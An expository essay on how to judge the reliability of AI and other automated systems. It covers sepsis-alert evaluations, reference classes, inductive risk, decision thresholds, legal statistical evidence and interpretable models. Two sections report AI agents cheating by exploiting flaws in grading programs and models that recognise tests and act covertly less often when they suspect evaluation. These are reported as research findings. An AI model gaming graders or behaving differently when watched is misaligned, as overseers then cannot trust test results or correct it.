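Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, so they need to say which process that is. A nurse who believes tonight's alert is believing a computer, but she is also believing this product, on this ward, about a patient over 70, in the middle of the night. Each description picks out a type of process with its own record. Frise describes the generality problem as specifying, in a principled way, which type determines whether her belief is justified. If the type is very broad, most of its record is irrelevant to her patient. If it is so narrow that it covers only tonight's alert, its record is a single case, either right or wrong, and her belief is justified whenever it is true.

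Frise adds that reliabilists rarely say which period of a process's record counts. Storm forecasts are right more often now than before modern instruments, and they may get worse if the climate becomes more erratic. A hospital must also choose a period when it assesses its alert system. If it counts every alert since installation, it may miss a recent decline in accuracy, and if it counts only last week's alerts, it has few to judge by. Frise argues that any plausible choice of period would lead reliabilists to misjudge whether some beliefs are justified.

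Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, report one proposed answer, that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range of cases similar to the present one, provided the range is large enough that success within it is no accident. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

The choice of what to count can turn a good result into a poor one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested software in Epic Systems' electronic medical records that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers evaluated it in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Counted by stay, its AUC was 0.86 (0.5 is chance), and 14.5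 percent of the stays it flagged were true positives. Counted by individual prediction, its AUC was 0.62, and only 4 percent of alerts were right.

To count by stay, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards any false alert that a sepsis patient set off two days too early. It also relies on knowing when sepsis began, which no one at the bedside knows in advance. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alert. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that counting by stay overstates the model's performance, though they admit that counting by prediction also involves arbitrary choices, such as how many hours ahead to look.

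The count by stay shows roughly whether the model flags a patient at some useful point. A nurse who has just heard an alert wants to know about that alert, so the 4 percent is more relevant to her. She doesn't need a general solution to the generality problem, but she does need anyone who reports a success rate to state what they counted.

### One patient, several probabilities

Suppose a 30-year-old man in one of the Boston hospitals scores above the alert threshold. Counting by stay, Tuttle and colleagues found that alerts were right for 22.9 percent of flagged patients under 34 and 15.6 percent of flagged men. He belongs to both groups, but they give no figure for men under 34. Such a figure would not be very reliable anyway, because only 54 stays in the youngest group involved sepsis.

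Philosophers call this the reference class problem. To estimate a probability for one person, someone has to put him in a class of similar people and count, but he belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A class of people exactly like him would contain nobody else. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them have paid. Ten of those attending are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent going by the whole crowd, 33 percent going by the Canadians and 10 percent going by the scouts. (Taken literally, the numbers give Alfred away. If he had not paid, nine scouts and two other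 people would have, which makes eleven. With twelve payers instead of ten the puzzle works.)

Machine learning has the same problem, because training a model amounts to finding such groupings automatically. Two calibrated models might give the same patient probabilities of 60 percent and 30 percent because they group patients differently. If this happened to thousands of patients, who got help would depend arbitrarily on which model the hospital chose.

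Roth and Tolbert distinguish the reference class problem for a single prediction about one person from the same problem for a model that makes predictions about many people. They argue that the problem need not arise in the second case, because when two models disagree about many people, those people form a class whose outcomes somebody can check.

Suppose that for a tenth of a hospital's patients, model A predicts an average risk of getting worse of 40 percent and model B predicts 20 percent, with A's prediction higher for every patient. The hospital follows enough of these patients to find that 21 percent get worse. Model A must be wrong about this group, so the engineers lower its predictions there by 19 percentage points. This also improves A's Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the patient gets worse and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.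 A's score falls by 0.19² within the group, and by a tenth of that, about 0.0036, over all patients. The engineers then look for another large group on which the models disagree and repeat the process. Since every correction lowers one model's score and no score can fall below zero, the process has to end, and by then the models nearly agree about nearly all patients.

The data requirements are modest for a health service, though large for a single ward. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that start with Brier scores of at most 0.1. Making them agree within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of people, with 95 percent confidence, takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

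The result has limits, some of which Roth and Tolbert state. The remaining 5 percent of people may still get very different predictions, and our 30-year-old may be one of them. The procedure needs fresh cases of the same kind as the ones people will use the models on. Agreement also doesn't show that the models can distinguish high-risk people from low-risk ones, since two models that gave everyone the average risk would agree perfectly. So the procedure gives a hospital a good answer to the charge that its choice of model is arbitrary, but it doesn't establish which of the 30-year-old's percentages is the real one.

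Whether a model agrees with the data depends on which groups somebody checks. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, states the general principle that calibration is always relative to a class of tests. It draws on a betting game that Verma explains at more length in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent risk must be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the patient gets worse. Her opponent, the Sceptic, tries to make money from her. If she quotes both 30 and 40 cents for the same ticket, the Sceptic can buy at 30, sell at 40 and gain 10 cents whatever happens. Such a set of trades is called a Dutch book, and a forecaster who never allows one is called coherent.

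A coherent forecaster can still lose steadily to a Sceptic who knows something that she has ignored. In the example of the thousand patients with a 30 percent forecast, a Sceptic who sees only the forecasts cannot profit, since 30 percent of these patients do get worse. But one who also sees the diagnoses can buy tickets on the kidney patients, which cost 30 cents and are worth 60 cents on average.

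The ICML paper concludes that reliability does not refer to a metaphysical ground truth. Its practical point is that "well calibrated" is an incomplete description until someone specifies for which groups and against which information. One can accept that point without accepting the conclusion, because once these are specified, whether the forecasts are well calibrated is a matter of fact.

### When the patients change

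So far, the next patient has come from the same population as the patients in the record. Engineers try to arrange this by setting aside part of their data before training a model, then testing the model on that part. Grote and colleagues explain that if nobody uses the test data to choose or adjust the model, its success rate on those data is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases from the same distribution. If the model succeeds on 95 percent of 10,000 random test cases, its true accuracy is very likely within half a percentage point of that figure.

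The guarantee no longer holds if the next case comes from a different distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases people tested a system on and the cases they use it on. It can happen naturally, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Using a model can also cause it, which researchers call performativity. For example, a forecast of an epidemic may lead a government to change its lockdown rules, and so alter the epidemic. In a related failure, a model learns a shortcut that doesn't work elsewhere, such as relying on annotations that one hospital's staff put in the margins of their scans.

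Epic's sepsis model is a well-documented case in which performance failed to carry over. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team tested it on their own patients and found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

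Distribution shift was only part of the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list limited generalisability as only one possible cause. Another is that Epic had compared the model with non-clinical outcome labels. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on her order may add nothing to what she knows.

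Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a regression with fixed coefficients and the second as a more flexible model that hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, after each had tuned it on local data. It did better than the first version at every site. They compared the sites by setting each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

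| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients. With Oregon's rate of sepsis and everything else unchanged, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been right.

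The 60 percent figure also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model flagged in advance. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning for about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there.

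Wong and colleagues checked whether the new version's scores were merely reflecting what doctors had already done. When they counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before these orders, depending on the site. This is good evidence that the model adds information beyond what the doctors' orders already show.

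The alerts were also live during the study, so they may have affected the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the study counts a correct warning as a false alarm. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests no large net effect, though the two errors could partly cancel each other out. The Boston hospitals avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to the clinical teams.

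Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, and their results support this. A hospital that relied on Oregon's figures could expect twice as many correct alerts as Michigan got, even with one company's product, local tuning and the same researchers' definition of sepsis.

### Testing AI like a drug

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London suggested treating opaque medical AI the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, develop the comparison and ask what people learn from testing a drug.

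Ratti and Zuchowski, building on work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, answer that a drug trial tests both a molecule and the conditions under which it works. A molecule cures people only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, in certain patients and alongside certain other treatments. Researchers find these conditions gradually by varying them and noting where the benefit stops. Ratti and Zuchowski call the result's reliability under those conditions "ensemble-reliability". A doctor also needs what they call "use-reliability", which is enough information about the conditions to judge whether the drug will work for her own patient.

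For an AI system, the corresponding conditions include who uses it, what data it receives, how its developers measured performance and what the output is for. Building a model to inform a doctor's decision does not justify using it to replace that decision. The sepsis model's alert threshold is a bit like a dose, and the right threshold in Michigan would have been far too sensitive at Emory.

This suggests testing in stages. A hospital could first run a system silently, as the Boston hospitals did, to measure how often its alerts are right and to set a threshold. It could then show the alerts to staff on a few wards, and next assign wards at random to work with or without them. Only this comparison with ordinary care can show whether the alerts help patients. After that, the hospital would keep checking the system, because patients and treatments change.

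Ratti and Zuchowski describe one such trial, in Sweden, in which 80,033 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by one radiologist with an AI system. In early results from 2023, the two groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the radiologists in the AI group had much less work. These results are more useful to a screening service than an AUC because they describe what happened when radiologists used the system.

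Trial results carry over less easily for software than for drugs. Grote and colleagues warn that randomised trials of machine learning raise methodological problems that drug trials do not. A drug is the same at every hospital, but each hospital in Wong's sepsis study had tuned the model on its own patients, so the four sites were in effect testing four related models. Tuning probably improves a model for local patients, but it weakens the evidence from other hospitals. Software also changes faster than drugs do. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version of Epic's model and more than 100 were still using the first, and a trial of one version would provide little evidence about the other.

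Ratti and Zuchowski accept that the procedure for drugs won't transfer to AI step by step. They use the analogy as a source of methods and regard their proposal as compatible with computational reliabilism. Used this way, the analogy is sound, and its most valuable lesson may be that testers should report the conditions under which a result holds. The analogy gives less support to the idea that a regulator could approve an AI system once and let everyone rely on the approval.

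### Scores that depend on the scorer

Sepsis alerts are easy to mark as right or wrong once the hospital has fixed a definition of sepsis. This is harder with AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and running a program. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating by the model. METR did not consider the figures robust.

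An agent cheats if it gets a passing mark without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading program. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks, does 50 properly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its success rate is 50 percent if graders count cheating as failure, 80 percent if they count it as success, and 71 percent (50 out of 70) if they exclude the runs with cheating. The choice can make an even bigger difference to a time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent's success rate falls to 50 percent. If counting cheating as success keeps the rate above 50 percent even on the longest tasks in the test, the time horizon has to be extrapolated beyond any task the agent tried.

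Somebody who wants a working program should count cheating as failure, because a program that only fools a grader is no use to her. But she can't assume that the resulting score is the agent's reliability on her own tasks. An agent that cheats when a test has a flaw may do the work properly when there is no flaw to exploit, or it may fail, and the runs in which it cheated don't show which. Testers can find out by fixing the flaws and running the tasks again.

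### When a system recognises a test

Better scoring does not help if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, reported on an attempt to train models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. The researchers found evidence that taking the situation for a test made models less likely to act covertly, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

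This is a kind of distribution shift, but it is harder to deal with. If a hospital's patients differ from Oregon's, the hospital can test the model on its own patients. If a model can detect tests, however, testing may itself create the difference. The record then shows how reliable the model is when it treats a task as a test, which may not be how reliable it is on the next real task. Running ten thousand more tests of the same sort would only make the estimate of the first rate more precise.

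Testers can make their cases more realistic, or reuse tasks from actual work, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. But the model may still detect a test even if its written reasoning no longer mentions one. Records of the model's behavior in ordinary use are better evidence if someone can check them, but they only become available once people are already relying on the model.

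## How do the costs of error change how much must be known?

Suppose a hospital has tested its alert system on its own patients and found that 15.4 percent of the alarms are right. To decide how to respond to an alarm, the staff also have to judge how bad each possible mistake would be. An alarm that is right this rarely may justify taking a blood sample but not operating.

### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that in science generally, how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should want to be very sure, while someone checking a batch of belt buckles can be less sure.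 Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Philosophers such as Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists could leave the people who use their results to weigh the consequences of error. This looks like a natural way to divide the work in a hospital, where the system can estimate a 30 percent risk and the doctor can decide whether that is high enough to act on. Rudner answered that anyone who says the probability is 30 percent has already accepted the hypothesis that it is 30 percent. This is not very convincing, since a person can be 30 percent confident of rain without accepting a theory about her own confidence.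 Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a better answer, which is that scientists take such risks long before they report any result. Its main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats different doses of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each examination produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxins look safer, which may lead to rules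 that are too weak to protect the public. One who calls every borderline growth a cancer may cause needless expense for industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have fully solved the problem, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

Machine learning has the same problem whenever people label the training cases. If doctors label every doubtful scan "cancer", a model trained on those scans will tend to give higher probabilities of cancer than if the doctors had labelled the doubtful scans "healthy". A hospital that sees only the probabilities can choose its own threshold, but it can't correct for how the doctors labelled doubtful scans if it doesn't know what they did.

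Douglas thinks the consequences of a mistake matter only to how much evidence is enough and which errors to guard against. They are not evidence about the facts, so the expense of regulating dioxins does not make them any safer. Some people, including Brian MacGillivray, still defend the ideal of a value-free science. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply that MacGillivray's criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument, but that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can settle.

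### When to act on an alarm

Once somebody has put a figure on the costs, simple decision theory gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient is ill, given the alarm. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the harm of treating a healthy patient, and let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that treatment would have prevented in an ill one. Treating a patient who triggers the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not treating has an expected cost of pM. So it is better to treat when

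pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

When 15.4 percent of alarms are right, there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so acting on an alarm is reasonable only if a miss is at least 5.5 times as bad as a needless intervention. In the intensive care unit where 81.8 percent of alarms are right, acting is reasonable even if a miss is only about 0.22 times as bad as a needless intervention.

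M is the harm that treatment would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the illness causes. If the treatment doesn't work, M is zero and no alarm can justify treating the patient, however accurate the system is.

The staff usually have more than two options. Suppose a needless bedside check costs 1 unit, needless treatment costs 20, and a missed illness costs 50. If a check always finds the illness in time, it is worth doing whenever the risk is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. Treating without a check is better than doing nothing only when the risk is above 20/70, or about 29 percent. At a risk of 15.4 percent, the nurse should therefore check the patient, but the doctor should not start treatment based on the alarm alone.

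### Knowing and acting

The stakes affect what people should do, and according to pragmatic encroachment, they also affect what people know. *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath, 2014) defends this view with the Victorian philosopher William Clifford's story of a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The paper compares him with a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. If the placard is right, Fantl and McGrath think, the visitor knows that the ship is seaworthy. But nobody should risk hundreds of lives based on a placard, so a shipowner with only that evidence would not know it.

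Fantl and McGrath's argument relies on the principle that if a person knows something, it is well enough supported to justify the actions it suggests in her situation. They imagine the shipowner talking to his son, who grants that the ship is seaworthy and will come home safely but can't see why this is a reason to think an inspection would be a waste of money. They find the son's position absurd. If his father knows that the ship is seaworthy, he should be able to use that knowledge in deciding what to do.

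The traditional view, often called purism, is that only evidence and other factors connected with truth affect whether a true belief is knowledge. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) illustrates the disagreement over this view with a host who learns that a guest has a peanut allergy. A purist can say that learning this changes how the host should act but not how much she knows about the food, because her evidence about it is the same.

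Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, surveys replies to arguments like Fantl and McGrath's. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who knows from studying a patient's chart that the left kidney has to come out, but should still check again before operating. If Brown is right, a person can know something and still need to check it before acting on it. Timothy Williamson suggests that someone in a high-stakes case may know a fact without knowing that she knows it, and that people judge this lack of further knowledge more harshly when more is at stake.

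Pragmatic encroachment helps explain how much justification knowledge requires if it doesn't require certainty. Any fixed percentage looks arbitrary, but the stakes offer a way to set the threshold. According to Kim, though, some versions of the view oddly imply that a person can gain knowledge simply because further evidence becomes harder to get. A doctor might then come to know that her diagnosis is correct because the laboratory has closed for the night and she can't easily order another test.

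Both sides of this debate would tell the nurse to check before giving a dangerous drug, so she doesn't have to settle it. Purism may still be the more convenient way to talk about automated decisions, because it lets a tester report one reliability figure to everybody, and each user can then weigh that figure against how bad an error would be in her case.

Schmidt and Blatt explore what follows for computational reliabilism if pragmatic encroachment is true. Higher moral stakes would then require a process to produce a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable, and require its assessor to give a fuller justification. For the rescue robot's radiation map, they want a very high rate, because a mistake could put emergency workers and the public in extreme danger. They also want assessors to consider error rates for different social groups, for instance when the robot detects people. A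 purist can accept most of this as advice about when to use the robot.

Treating something as safe can require much more certainty than treating it as dangerous, however, so a single threshold that rises with the stakes can be misleading. Suppose that walking into a contaminated room is 999 times as bad as making a needless detour. The officer should then stay out if the chance of contamination is above one in a thousand. She needs to be extremely sure the room is safe before entering, but even a 1 percent chance of contamination is enough reason to stay out. Schmidt and Blatt do say that assessors may need separate limits for false positives and false negatives.

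### How much testing a low error rate takes

High stakes can require error rates so low that they are very hard to establish. Suppose a system can either decide a case itself or pass it to a person who will get it right, and a wrong decision is 10,000 times as bad as passing the case on. The system should decide by itself only if its error rate is below one in 10,000.

The best possible test result is a long run of trials with no failures. If the true error rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. If we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for r, we get about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support an error rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and it takes 30,000 to support a limit of one in 10,000. 95 percent confidence means that if the true error rate were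 above the limit, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

Even one failure in the 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. The tester also had to choose a confidence level, here 95 percent, which is the sort of choice Rudner had in mind. If she wants 99 percent instead, she needs about 46,000 trials without a failure.

The rat study shows that a small test can miss a real risk. Each dose group contained only 50 female rats, which Douglas notes is too few to detect a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. Even if this cancer never occurred in untreated rats, there would be about a 60 percent chance of seeing no cases among 50 rats given that dose. By the 3/n rule, finding no cases in a group of 50 supports only the conclusion that the rate is at most about 6 percent. Some scientists nevertheless took the lack of a significant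 effect at the lowest dose as a sign that dioxins are harmless below a certain level. Larger studies would help, but Douglas cites an estimate of about $3 million for a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats.

The rule also fails if the trials are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 readings from each of 100 patients, and the system gets either all of a patient's readings right or all of them wrong. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, which support only the claim that the error rate is at most 3 percent. A tester can make the same mistake by asking a chatbot thousands of near-identical questions.

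If the trials are not representative of real cases, the true error rate can be above the limit no matter how many trials the system passes. Suppose the trials leave out a type of patient who makes up 2 percent of the ward, and the system is always wrong about these patients. It could pass a million trials and still be wrong in 2 percent of real cases. After a software update, the tester should, strictly speaking, start counting again unless she has good reason to think the update did not affect the error rate.

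### Stakes and opacity

When testing can't establish a low enough error rate, people need other kinds of evidence. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that greater inductive risk calls for both more outside evidence that a model fits the world and more transparency about how it works. She compares two deep neural networks. One classifies photos of skin as melanoma or healthy moles. The other, which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built in 2018, classifies photos of faces by sexual orientation. Wang and Kosinski wanted to support a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones.

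The two networks are about equally opaque, but doctors already have good evidence linking a mole's appearance to melanoma (although the network was accurate only on light skin, because of its training data). The supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. People have also used theories about reading character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination all over the world. Sullivan concludes that researchers need much stronger evidence before they accept the link that the second network's results seem to show.

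They also need to look more closely at what the network relies on. Using a method that highlights the parts of a photo that matter most to the result, researchers found that the network relied heavily on superficial features such as makeup and hairstyle. This undermines the network's support for the hormone theory, which is about the shape of the face. Such methods can be misleading, so Sullivan thinks that researchers studying a high-risk model should use a more reliable method even if it requires much more computing power.

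Sullivan limits her claim to using models to explain and understand the world. But an example in her other paper, *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), suggests that a similar point often holds when models are used in practice. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying and could recover at home, and a neural network gave the most accurate predictions. A more readable model trained on the same data gave patients with asthma a very low risk, because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care and the treatment kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and did not use it.

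More testing on past patients would not have exposed this fault, since asthma patients in the records did have a low risk of dying. A trial in which hospitals sent some of them home might have exposed it, but some of those patients could have died. This is the best reason for demanding more transparency when the stakes are high. That reason is much weaker when people can safely test a system on cases like the ones they will use it on.

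### Deciding against a person

The decision threshold also applies to courts. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. But at the rodeo where only ten of the thousand spectators paid, if the police arrest a spectator at random, the probability that he sneaked in is 99 percent. Almost nobody thinks a court should convict him on that probability alone.

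The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced the gatecrasher case in 1977 with different numbers. Only 499 of the thousand people paid, and the organisers sue one of the thousand for the price of a ticket. A civil court usually needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that this person did not pay is 50.1 percent. If that were enough, the organisers could sue all thousand people, win every time, and collect a second payment from the 499 who had already paid.

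A real case from Massachusetts raised a similar problem in 1945. A woman said that a bus had forced her car off the road at night, and her main evidence against the company she sued was that no other company was licensed to run buses on that street. The court held that this was not enough. In the version philosophers usually discuss, the Blue company runs 80 percent of the buses in a town, the Red company runs the rest, and a bus of unknown colour injures someone. Most people don't think the 80 percent is enough to make Blue pay. Yet if the companies ran equal numbers of buses and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time said the bus was blue, many people would find against Blue, although the probability would be the same.

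Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the court needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence with the right kind of causal connection to the fact in question. If the bus was blue, its colour helped cause the witness to say "blue", but the accident had no effect on how many buses Blue runs. The ward's alert fits this account well, because a patient's illness affects her heart rate. A credit score based on the applicant's own missed payments fits it fairly well, since the same money troubles may cause him to miss future payments, while an average for his neighbourhood fits it less well. But it is hard to say which causal connections are of the right kind, because living in a poor area may also make it harder to repay a loan.

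In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher started from a different feature of the cases. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still run 80 percent of the buses. They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. But they don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, because this could mean accepting more wrong verdicts. They think it matters mainly because of incentives. If courts convicted people based on how many others had sneaked in, a person at the rodeo could hardly protect himself by buying a ticket, so he would have less reason to buy one.

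This seems the more useful account for automated decisions, because it suggests asking whether the output would have been different if the person had behaved differently. Sullivan makes a related comparison between COMPAS, a program that US judges have used in sentencing and parole decisions, and an imaginary program that predicts cancer. Suppose both use a person's postcode, COMPAS because police make more arrests in that area and the cancer program because the area used to be a toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably offer someone extra screening because of where she lives. But a prisoner who is refused parole because of where he lives can object that the decision should depend on what he would do, not on what people like him do. Sullivan thinks the explanation has to connect the statistics with morally relevant facts about this prisoner, though she doesn't say that the judge must ignore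 the postcode.

Defenders of moral encroachment think that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On a simple version, a belief that could wrong someone needs stronger evidence than one that could not. This can't explain the bus case, because if strength just means probability, the witness's evidence is no stronger than the statistics. In a more promising version, Sarah Moss argues that people judging an individual often have a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. Someone who can't rule that out doesn't know the individual is guilty, even if the probability is 99 percent. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that morality has no such effect on justification, and that when a belief based on a stereotype seems unjustified, the believer has usually misread the evidence.

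Others think that accuracy is what matters. David Papineau, for example, argues that courts do harm when they insist on knowledge and reject statistical evidence that would make their verdicts more accurate. Relying on the statistics would indeed lead to fewer errors in cases like the bus accident. Suppose there are 100 such accidents, and Blue causes 80 of them. A court that always finds against Blue will be wrong 20 times, while one that never finds against anyone will leave all 100 victims without compensation. Courts already convict some defendants mainly because of a DNA match, whose strength depends on statistics about how rare the profile is.

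This is a strong reply to the view that statistics should never count against a person. But counting errors doesn't show who suffers from them or how people will respond. Under the first rule, Blue would pay for all 100 accidents and Red for none, so Red would have less reason to make its drivers careful. A bank that refuses everyone in a postcode may make fewer mistakes overall than one that checks each applicant's payment history. But its wrongful refusals will all fall on residents of that postcode who would have repaid, and paying their bills on time will not help them get a loan.

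## What do explanations of an opaque model show?

A bank with an opaque model may be refusing people partly because of their postcode without anyone at the bank knowing it. To find out what drives the refusals, the bank can switch to a model that is simple enough to read. Or it can keep the opaque model and apply a second, simpler method that produces an account of each output afterwards. Researchers call such an account a post-hoc explanation, and they call it faithful to the degree that it reports what the model in fact relied on. (Whether the bank owes the applicant an explanation is a separate question.)

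### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her main example is COMPAS, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Its workings are secret, and it uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was no more accurate than a short list of rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

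An algorithm called CORELS found these rules. It searches for the list with the lowest score, which is the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

A judge can see at once that the list leaves out how serious the current crime is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

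COMPAS is weak evidence about complex models, though. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. Her other examples are stronger evidence. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, and readable models predicted defaults just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1 percent. Readable results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because they let her team find and correct problems in the data.

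She also gives a general reason to expect good readable models to exist. If many different models do about equally well on the same data, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible but not guaranteed, and whether it holds depends on the kind of data.

In Rudin's best examples, the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of missed payments. A photo is a grid of pixels, and a rule about one pixel's brightness would be meaningless. For images, she describes a network that compares parts of a new photo with parts of its training photos. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those in training photos of that species. These comparisons determine the output, so the explanation is faithful. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and nobody can interpret that part.

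Language is harder still. A short list of words may be enough to sort messages by topic, but the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, and a chatbot has to write an answer rather than choose between two labels. No readable model does this nearly as well as a large language model, so Rudin's advice can't help the guidebook writer who asked about the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

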